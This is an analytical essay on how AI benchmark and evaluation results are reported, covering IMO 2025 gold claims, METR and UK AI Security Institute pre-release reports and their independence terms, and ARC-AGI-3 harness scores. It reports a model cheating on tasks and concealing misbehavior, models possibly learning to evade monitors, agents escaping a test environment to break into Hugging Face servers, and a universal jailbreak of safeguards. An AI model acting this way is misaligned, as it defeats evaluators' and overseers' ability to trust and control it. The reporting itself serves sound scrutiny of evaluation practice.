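| How much computing did it use? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Would it score as well again? | Unknown | Unknown |

Apart from the marks, the two results had the same standing. Google acknowledged at the very end of its post, below the names of more than a hundred contributors, that the olympiad had confirmed its answers but that the review did not cover "our system, processes, or underlying model". Near the top of the post, where most people would stop reading, Google wrote that coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its results, without mentioning this limit.

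Small changes to the method can change the score a great deal. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former gold medallist, asked people to imagine a team leader who gives the students hints, allows them several days, or submits only the best of six papers. Students who might miss a bronze medal under exam conditions could then reach gold reliably. Within days, researchers did something similar with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use. They got it to solve the same five problems with some human help, including a suggestion to try induction on the first. The finished proof may not show that such a hint was given.

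Selection among attempts is just as hard to detect. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compared a model that picks the strongest of its own attempts to several students who work separately and hand in one paper. Myers would allow the model to choose, but would not allow a person to pick the best of a hundred attempts. Google disclosed that its model explored several solutions in parallel but did not say how many. A company could also withhold a bad result, whereas the olympiad publishes even the marks of students who score zero.

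Some of the olympiad's markers disputed the word "officially". The volunteer grader in *IMO 2025* called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that asking a couple of coordinators is very different from using a channel endorsed by all the officials. In normal marking, coordinators consult one another and hear from team leaders to keep marks consistent. Google said that coordinators had applied the same criteria as for students, but did not say how many had read its proofs. Since the olympiad's president confirmed Google's score by name, the company could fairly call the *score* official. The complaint applies better to the company representatives who carried laptops around the closing party and asked coordinators for marks on the spot.

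### "Level", "standard" and "won"

Wei announced "gold medal-level performance", and Google's headline used "gold-medal standard". The two phrases are about equally good, and both are more accurate than "won gold", because no AI system could compete for a medal. Axios nevertheless reported that Google had "officially entered the competition".

"Level" and "standard" still suggest a lasting ability. Readers would expect a student at gold-medal level to do well again next year, and one six-problem exam is weak evidence for that. Dolinar's phrase, "a gold medal score", is better because it describes only the marks. Google had grounds to write that olympiad coordinators had given its proofs a gold-medal score. OpenAI had grounds to write that three former medallists it chose had given its proofs 35 points, which would be enough for gold if the official markers agreed. Wei described the grading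 in his thread but also wrote "we have IMO gold" there.

News outlets shortened the claim further. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) opened with both companies saying that their models "won gold medals". Its next sentence accurately described AI systems crossing the gold-medal scoring threshold. An agency report in Free Malaysia Today, *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), used the same figures to report a human victory, comparing the models with the five contestants who had perfect scores. It included Dolinar's confirmation near the top and Dolinar's caution in the last sentence.

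### A true claim that carried little information

Even if both scores were correct, they were weak evidence of progress. Epoch AI based its argument on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team. Chen rated the five solved problems 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one 50, a level he calls "brutal". In May, Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad. AlphaProof, Google's specialized system, had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where a new ability might have shown up. Epoch attributed this gap to bad luck in the choice of problems.

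Riehl was skeptical of the hype but thought the new models had done much better than those already on sale. She wrote that the commercial models tested by MathArena, an independent benchmark project, had not produced one fully correct solution to the 2025 problems. Epoch reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved the problem rated 25 in the same test. Epoch counted the best of four attempts, which may explain the disagreement.

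Solving such problems sometimes is much easier than solving all five in one sitting. If a model solves each problem half the time, independently of the others, it gets all five about 3% of the time. To get all five half the time, it needs a success rate of about 87% on each. Epoch acknowledged this and considered reliability the real achievement, since each model had a single submission and the proofs had no gaps. But whether a single submission shows reliability depends on how many attempts it was chosen from and who chose it. The coordinators could confirm the proofs, but the olympiad had said it could not validate these details, so the evidence for reliability came from the companies.

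### The cost of waiting

Google had stronger evidence but announced second. Luong told Axios that Google had waited for the olympiad's certification and out of respect for the students. Over the weekend, before Google announced, a rumor spread that it was waiting for its publicity department. Willison mentioned the rumor and then corrected it in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a blog entry named after Google's post.

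The delay probably hurt Google less than its supporters feared. In headlines published by 22 July, Reuters reported that Google had clinched gold while OpenAI "also claims win", and Jackson questioned whether OpenAI had won at all. Google gave up two days of attention for the president's confirmation, which looks like a good trade. It would have been a worse one if reporters had lost interest by Monday, or if the olympiad had held Google to the reported date of 28 July. Hassabis said that Google had permission to publish when it did, but he did not say whether OpenAI's post had prompted it.

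The embargo was meant to protect the students, but it delayed only the companies that respected it, and the students lost more. The volunteer grader complained that coverage of the olympiad now focused on AI, and blamed the early announcement for the rush that followed, including the requests for marking at the closing dinner.

The organisers had little influence over OpenAI because their main leverage was the official marking, and OpenAI had found its own markers. The organisers could have sent every major lab the same written request and published it. That would not have bound OpenAI, but it would have prevented any dispute about what the company knew.

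AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported that the organisers had a more formal process by 2026. Companies had to submit solutions within a time limit and received the problems only after the students had taken the exam. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, and Xiaohongshu said that the rules had banned human intervention during the test. The same week, Deedy Das, an American investor, posted on LinkedIn that he had given the problems to four other models himself and that all had scored 42.

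## METR and UK AI Security Institute reports on OpenAI models, 2025 to 2026

The olympiad's president could confirm that a proof was correct but not how a company's model had produced it. METR gets much more information when it tests an unreleased OpenAI model, including the model's written reasoning and the company's answers to questions about training. In return, METR accepts confidentiality, and OpenAI has to approve what METR publishes. Since August 2025, METR has disclosed these terms in its OpenAI reports under the heading "Note on independence".

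### The note on independence

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, and some people mistook this for an audit. In a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and there was no formal agreement that they would affect a release. It had also never had access to the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI deployed.

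METR published its GPT-5 report on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model, and included a note on independence with a footnote. Sato, the METR staff member who listed what OpenAI's review had removed, mentioned two items besides the extracts of reasoning: some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI six days before the launch, and detail and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", a set of questions that OpenAI had answered about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), those answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. With that detail removed, readers could see only part of METR's reason for trusting its result.

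Sato also agreed that the report should have specified which model METR tested. It was gpt-5-thinking, one of several models OpenAI offered under the GPT-5 name. OpenAI's system card was clearer about this than METR's report.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, opens with a two-sentence note disclosing that METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". Seven months later, METR used the same two sentences for GPT-5.6 Sol, with almost the same footnote. One of the few changes was that METR called the work an "evaluation" instead of a "pilot".

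In the Sol report, METR mentioned only OpenAI's power of approval in the note itself. It used the footnote to describe the informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that had become public.

An informal understanding lasts only while both sides want it to, so readers also need to know about the legal right. METR's statement that the review changed no conclusions or tone is reassuring about this report. But OpenAI had little reason to object to the report, because METR had concluded that the model was not especially dangerous. Nobody outside the two organisations knows what OpenAI would do with an alarming draft. If it blocked one, the public would probably never see the report or its note, so readers can't tell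 from published notes how often a lab blocks a report.

METR said "some readers" would want to know about the legal right, but it belongs in the main note because it is the fact most likely to change how much someone relies on the report. METR also didn't explain why OpenAI's communications staff, who look after the company's reputation, had to approve the post. Lawyers and researchers can check a text for trade secrets.

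### Three time horizons for one model

For Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a second version it called "railfree", and access to the model's raw reasoning. It also sent a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated answers to an earlier METR questionnaire. METR then ran its usual suite of software tasks and found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test, or uses a method the task rules out, instead of doing the work.

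METR published an estimate for each way of treating those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

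The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, mostly by timing people who do it. It then fits a logistic curve, which describes how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and b is how steeply success falls. The time horizon is h, the length at which the chance of success is exactly one half.

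Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks. In 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly on eight, cheats on five and fails seven. If evaluators count the cheating as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time on the long tasks and the curve gives a time horizon of about 8.5 hours. If they exclude the five attempts, it succeeds on eight of 15 and the horizon is about 22 hours. If they count them as successes, it succeeds 65% of the time and the horizon is about 150 hours. The last two horizons are longer than any task in the example, so they depend on the curve keeping its shape where there is no data.

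Each treatment of the cheating also requires an assumption. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks without cheating, which is probably too harsh in some cases. Counting it as success assumes that the model could have solved all of them honestly, or that an employer wouldn't mind how it got the answer. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, leaving the attempts out removes the tasks it was likely to fail and makes it look better. Leaving out Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

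METR had faced this problem on a smaller scale when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. METR counted those 14 as failures and got a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting them as successes would have given about 3 hours 50 minutes, still within the published interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR could lead with one number and explain the other further down because the choice didn't affect its conclusion.

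With Sol, the choice of how to treat cheating multiplied the result by at least 24. The 71-hour and 270-hour estimates lie outside the standard estimate's 5-to-40-hour interval because that interval doesn't cover uncertainty about this choice. Someone who read only "11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40)" would reasonably think that 71 hours was very unlikely. METR had to publish the alternatives to prevent that mistake.

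METR called none of the three estimates a robust measurement. The highest was well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and the middle one was too uncertain to be very useful. The lowest followed the standard method but depended on how well METR had detected the cheating and on its decision to treat every case as a failure. METR also warned that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

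Publishing three numbers can look indecisive, and a journalist could still have picked the largest. At least one outlet, eWeek, handled the numbers well. Its July 2026 headline was about the uncertainty, and the article explained that the 270-hour figure was outside the test's reliable range. But the article appeared more than a month after METR's post, when there was less pressure to find a quick headline.

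### What METR concluded anyway

METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because it was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models. METR also concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

The other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that METR relied on are both real evidence. A model that could automate AI research would probably stand out on many benchmarks, and most new models have been modest improvements on the ones before. But the scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and METR's summary doesn't list them. The trend helps predict what a typical new model can do but is much less useful for finding out whether this one is an exception, which is a large part of why anyone tests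 a model before release.

The conclusion was probably right, and METR was open about what it was based on. An evaluator in this position could make the order of the argument clearer by opening with the measurement problem, so that a reader who remembers only the first sentence still learns something true: "We could not measure this model's time horizon reliably. OpenAI's benchmark scores and past trends suggest that it is not far ahead of existing models."

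METR was more generous to OpenAI when it discussed Sol's bad behavior. The model cheated and concealed misbehavior in METR's tests and in internal incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because the behavior was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR reasoned that a company that notices small problems would probably notice worse ones, such as a model that systematically seeks power. It added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it.

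The argument is somewhat persuasive, but almost any result could support it. If a company finds misbehavior, that suggests its monitoring works. If it finds none, either the model has improved or it has learned to evade the monitors. METR acknowledged that a normal pre-release evaluation cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Without that access, METR had good reason to praise OpenAI for reporting incidents but less reason to infer that OpenAI would catch catastrophic ones.

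METR sometimes has to trust what a lab tells it, as it did when evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI assured METR that it had not deliberately suppressed the model's relevant abilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR listed these assurances in a table and wrote that it had not verified them but was assuming they were true. The table is a good example for other evaluators because it lets readers see which parts of the conclusion would fail if the company was wrong. METR also had little time. OpenAI named the final version of the model on 11 November and warned METR the next day that a bug might have affected it and that the tests should ideally be run again. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

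### Private reports and the silent exit

METR had obtained better publication terms only a month before the Sol report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report that the companies had no right to approve. It sent them a draft a week before publication, for notice only, although it made minor edits after their comments.

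Each company could also leave the project silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. Readers who see four companies named therefore can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. This option probably made companies more willing to join, but those with worse results had more reason to use it.

Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it conceded that this was a subjective judgment. It also had a "relatively high bar" for challenging redactions.

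METR admitted that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim when the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It had just explained that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment calls. Cutting weak, irrelevant claims is normal editing, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access may require stronger evidence for criticism than for praise. Readers cannot check whether METR did so here. METR stands by its conclusions, and few organisations would have volunteered this information.

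METR had described the May terms as a meaningful advance on arrangements in which its reports needed company approval. In June, the report on the next OpenAI model, Sol, again needed the company's approval.

### Reports that Anthropic could edit

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and METR's summary of its evaluation appeared the same day in the model's system card and on METR's website. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary itself. Anthropic "had the opportunity to review and edit the text", and METR approved the final version.

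OpenAI could refuse to approve METR's text, while Anthropic could rewrite it, subject to METR's agreement. That sign-off is a real protection, because METR could have refused to put its name to the result. But it shows only that METR found the final text acceptable, not that it would have chosen those words. The three sentences of the Opus note also leave out whether Anthropic's review changed any conclusions or the tone, which METR had covered for Sol.

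METR hasn't disclosed these terms consistently. METR (2026) opened its June summary on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, without an independence note, less than three weeks before it published the long footnote about OpenAI. METR (2026) included the three sentences in its 1 September report on Mythos 5.1, and METR (2026) used them again for Mythos 5.2 in November. If every report carried a standard note, readers wouldn't have to guess whether a missing one means full independence or an oversight.

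METR had about ten business days of access to Opus 5.5. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR was careful to say that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its goals and behavior are what its developers intend.

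Anthropic's own documents were worded more loosely. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), under the heading for its scaling policy, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It then added, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." That seems to be true, but findings can be consistent with a conclusion and still give it little support. Readers who saw the sentence under that heading could easily think that outsiders had confirmed Anthropic's compliance with its policy.

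Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and a firm called Frontier Design among the external evaluators that tested the model before release, but does not describe what they tested. The next sentence praises the model's results on Anthropic's own alignment test. Nothing on the page attributes those results to METR, but a reader in a hurry might. Anthropic could have avoided this by adding a few words, such as "METR tested its ability to speed up AI research".

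In the autumn METR became more explicit about how Anthropic had used its powers over reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments, but changed no conclusions.

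Two weeks later, Anthropic redacted much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed in its opening paragraph that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Under transparency principles it had published in October, it also had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and quoted Anthropic's explanation that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

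| METR report | What the lab could do | What METR disclosed about the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Approve or refuse the post | No change to conclusions or tone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve or refuse the post | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Edit the text, with METR's sign-off | Not covered in the note |
| Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Veto or redact | No redactions, minor edits |
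| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

The November wording is the best of these because METR covered the lab's power, its use of that power and the effect on the findings. However, readers also had the least evidence available to them in this case. They could learn exactly how much was missing, but they had to rely on METR's account of what the missing evidence showed.

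### The safeguards that the UK institute could not check

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking abilities and the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from exploiting them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and the institute could not verify the final version.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could also complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release it to the public and rely on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests, with exceptions for vetted users.

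Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem. It said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. It also disclosed that the institute had been unable "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

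OpenAI deserves credit for including that last fact. But its documents present two easily confused kinds of outside testing together. The government institute broke an earlier configuration and could not check the new one, while testers in campaigns run by OpenAI checked the new one. Readers could wrongly conclude that independent experts found a vulnerability and then confirmed that it was fixed.

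The campaigns also could show at most that the final configuration blocked known attacks, whereas the institute's six hours measured how long a skilled team needed to find a new one. Nobody published a matching figure for the launch version, which might have withstood attack for six hours or six days. OpenAI could have written: "The UK institute broke an earlier version of these safeguards in six hours. We have changed them, and the institute has not been able to verify the new version."

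Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that companies had no obligation to listen to the institute. He acknowledged that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI had other defenses, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. His criticism is fair for the safeguards, but it applies less to the capability finding, because changing the safeguards doesn't make the model any worse at hacking. An evaluator that publishes both kinds of result on launch day should therefore state which version was tested for each.

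### The October 2026 dismissals

Evaluators depend on lab employees to answer questions and explain what they are looking at. On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three employees. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

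The three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed this account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story of 9 October carried by ABC News, gives both sides. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was being fired for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, made public in July, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details.

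Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

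OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

The two accounts may partly describe the same events. An employee who believed he was doing his job could have told METR something that OpenAI's procedures did not allow him to share. Or OpenAI could have used its procedures as a pretext. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth without knowing what Korbak sent to METR.

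Either way, the dismissals could make METR's work harder. In the Sol report, METR cited OpenAI's willingness to share internal incidents as one reason for reassurance. Employees who saw a colleague lose his job, by his account because of how he talked to METR, may now share less than their company permits, and METR would have no way of knowing what they left out.

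## GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: two scores from one evaluator

ARC Prize had more freedom than METR when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Its policy bars labs from editing or delaying its results. It published both of Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, 62.7% and 99.9%, on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI put the 99.9% near the top of its launch page and left out the 62.7%. Just below, it quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, on how Astra compared with humans. His figure came from the more favorable of the two test conditions, but this wasn't in the quotation.

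### How ARC-AGI-3 scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games. A model receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and chooses one action at a time, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and the later levels combine what the player has learned. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the games and reported that humans could solve all of them and that the leading AI models scored below 1%.

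The score depends on how many actions a model needs. About 500 members of the public played the games before the benchmark came out, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. Private reasoning doesn't count as an action, so longer reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score.

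### What each harness keeps between moves

An AI model retains no information between requests unless the software around it, called the harness, supplies that information again. A single game takes many requests, so the harness largely determines what the model can learn from its earlier moves.

In July 2026 OpenAI said that ARC Prize's official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see a record of its past moves with some brief notes. Suppose it worked out on its tenth move that clicking a red square shifts a blue wall. If the notes didn't mention this, it would have to work out the rule again on the eleventh. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the record of the tenth move would eventually disappear.

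In September, ARC Prize called its minimal setup the Standard harness. It lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses for the whole game. If a red square matters, for example, the model has to recognise that and write it down.

The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a lab built for its own model. OpenAI's software preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the software condenses it (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. On the eleventh move, the model still has its conclusion about the red square, even if it didn't make a note of it.

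ARC Prize ran Astra once with each harness at each of six reasoning settings (costs are to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
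| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings. When effort was held constant, the adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than its best score with the Standard harness.

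That last score is puzzling because a model that does no private reasoning should have little of it to preserve. Compaction or a fuller record of the game may therefore account for most of the score. The "none" setting may also leave some reasoning on. ARC Prize didn't explain the result, or why Astra scored twice as high on "none" as on "low" in the Standard harness. Some of this could be chance, since each setting was run only once.

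All twelve runs also broke ARC Prize's spending rule. Its testing policy still caps each run on the semi-private set at $10,000, and the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limit it to systems below that amount. In 2024 ARC Prize ruled o3's larger run ineligible under the same limit. It didn't mention the limit in its post on Astra, although the cheapest run cost about $17,300. ARC Prize may have had a good reason to raise the limit, since a game takes far more requests than a static puzzle. But readers can use a policy to check an evaluator only if it matches what the evaluator does. At the listed prices the twelve runs cost about $358,500 in total, and ARC Prize didn't disclose in the post who paid.

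### Which harness is fairer?

ARC Prize originally refused to use any lab's special harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who built software around it. The Decoder reported a test with Duke University that supported this position. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

In July, OpenAI had made a more general objection, that scores from the official harness reflected the harness's memory limits as well as the model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, which surprised OpenAI because Sol had beaten a Pokémon game and solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used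 about a sixth as many output tokens.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers created "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if evaluators clearly reported the settings and the cost.

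Five weeks later, ARC Prize published the Astra results and explained that the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its lab designed for it. ARC Prize also wrote that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

OpenAI has the better argument about what customers will experience. The adapter may also be closer to what the human testers experienced, since people remember what they were thinking on the previous move. ARC Prize's policy is to test humans and machines the same way as far as possible, and erasing a model's reasoning after every move seems inconsistent with that policy.

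The Standard harness is still useful for judging whether the model itself has improved, which requires at least one condition that stays the same. Labs build different memory features, so adapter scores compare combinations of model and software. It is also uncomfortable for an evaluator to add a condition after a lab complains and then announce that lab's record under it. ARC Prize handled this sensibly by adding a second score instead of replacing the first and promising to publish both for future models.

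### The comparison that spread

In a table near the bottom of its launch page, OpenAI listed Astra's score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's own API harness, with two settings changed to make the test more like real use. It didn't mention there that Sol's score came from a different harness, or that Astra had scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

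This comparison exaggerates Astra's improvement over Sol:

| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's launch table | 7.8%, Standard harness | 99.9%, Provider Adapter |
| Same type of harness, semi-private games | 7.8%, Standard harness | 62.7%, Standard harness |
| Closest match with the lab's memory features | 38.3%, public games, run by OpenAI | 99.9%, semi-private games, run by ARC Prize |

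The second row compares like with like, and its eightfold increase in under two months is remarkable on its own. The official harness may have changed between the two tests, though. In July, OpenAI mentioned that it dropped old messages, while in September ARC Prize mentioned notes that last for the whole game. If ARC Prize improved the harness in between, Sol might score somewhat better on it now.

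OpenAI had published the 38.3% in the third row five weeks earlier. It's an imperfect match because the games differ. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, yet Sol scored higher on them than on the semi-private ones, so nobody can simply convert one score into the other. But OpenAI could have shown the 38.3% with a note. Instead, it gave its new model the memory features it had just argued were essential and used the old model's score without them.

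The comparison with Claude has the same weakness. TNW (The Next Web) reported that a harness built by Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. In July, Zeng and colleagues had reported about 99% on the public games with two other Claude models and 95% with Sol. Their harness had the model write each game's rules as a program, reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting, and kept the better score. Chollet's rule would probably exclude both harnesses, because they do much more than preserve memory. Still, these results show that other models can get close to 100% with enough help.

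TNW later admitted that its launch coverage was among the stories that set 99.9% beside 7.8%. Other writers avoided this by reading ARC Prize's post. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower score on launch day. Willison gave both scores, named the harnesses and included the costs. They could do this because ARC Prize published on the same day as OpenAI. If ARC Prize had used the 30 days its policy allows, the 62.7% score would have come out long after most of the coverage.

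TNW also concluded that OpenAI was "not hiding anything", since any developer can use the features behind the higher score. That is fair about the harness. ARC Prize ran the 99.9% test itself and called both scores state of the art. The higher score is probably a better guide for someone deciding whether to buy Astra, so it would be reasonable to lead a product page with it. But the table was misleading because it footnoted only Astra's score, so readers couldn't tell that the scores beside it came from different conditions.

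By December, news coverage was reporting the test condition along with the score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% and said in the article's opening summary that it needed "a special test setup".

### "Effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark"

OpenAI's page quotes Kamradt describing Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", because it needed fewer actions than ARC Prize's human baseline on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize's post, the 96% came from the run using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. That run scored 98.6%, so the 99.9% just above the quotation came from a different run.

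The quotation is accurate for the results with the adapter. If anything, "parity" understates them, because Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average. With the Standard harness, however, Astra scored 62.7%, well short of the 100% that would mean matching the baseline throughout. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to master the Standard harness condition.

OpenAI shares responsibility for omitting the harness with ARC Prize, which left it out of the same claim in the summary at the top of its own post. That summary also compares Astra with "the median tested human", although the baseline excludes people who failed to finish a level. A journalist who copied either version of the claim would have had to read much further to learn about the harness.

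"Human parity" also depends on which humans Astra is compared with. OpenAI estimated in July, from ARC Prize's records of play, that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra may have passed that average even with the Standard harness, although the games were different. It passed the people who finished each level only with the adapter. Kamradt's phrase could mean either comparison, and a general reader would have no reason to suspect that there were two.

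Kamradt also called Astra "the best model we've ever tested". OpenAI's table has no ARC-AGI-3 scores for Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, which were among Astra's strongest competitors. Willison noticed on launch day that Fable 5 had no published result. Kamradt's claim can be true and still mislead readers who assume that ARC Prize tested the main competitors on the same games.

Kamradt's use of "our" for ARC Prize's baseline caused a different problem in Japanese. In OpenAI's Japanese version of the page, Kamradt appears to describe a human baseline set by OpenAI and to call Astra the best model OpenAI has ever tested. The translator, human or machine, seems to have assumed that "our" and "we" on an OpenAI page meant OpenAI. As a result, an outside evaluator's judgment reads as the company's judgment of its own product, but is still attributed to the evaluator. The error was almost certainly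 an accident, but ARC Prize could have caught it by asking to check translations of its president's words.

English-language coverage presented the quotation as independent confirmation. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* quoted it and called it "third-party verification of a genuine jump". The jump was genuine and ARC Prize had verified it, but the article didn't mention the harness. Readers therefore didn't learn that the result relied on OpenAI's memory features, or that ARC Prize had a much lower score without them.

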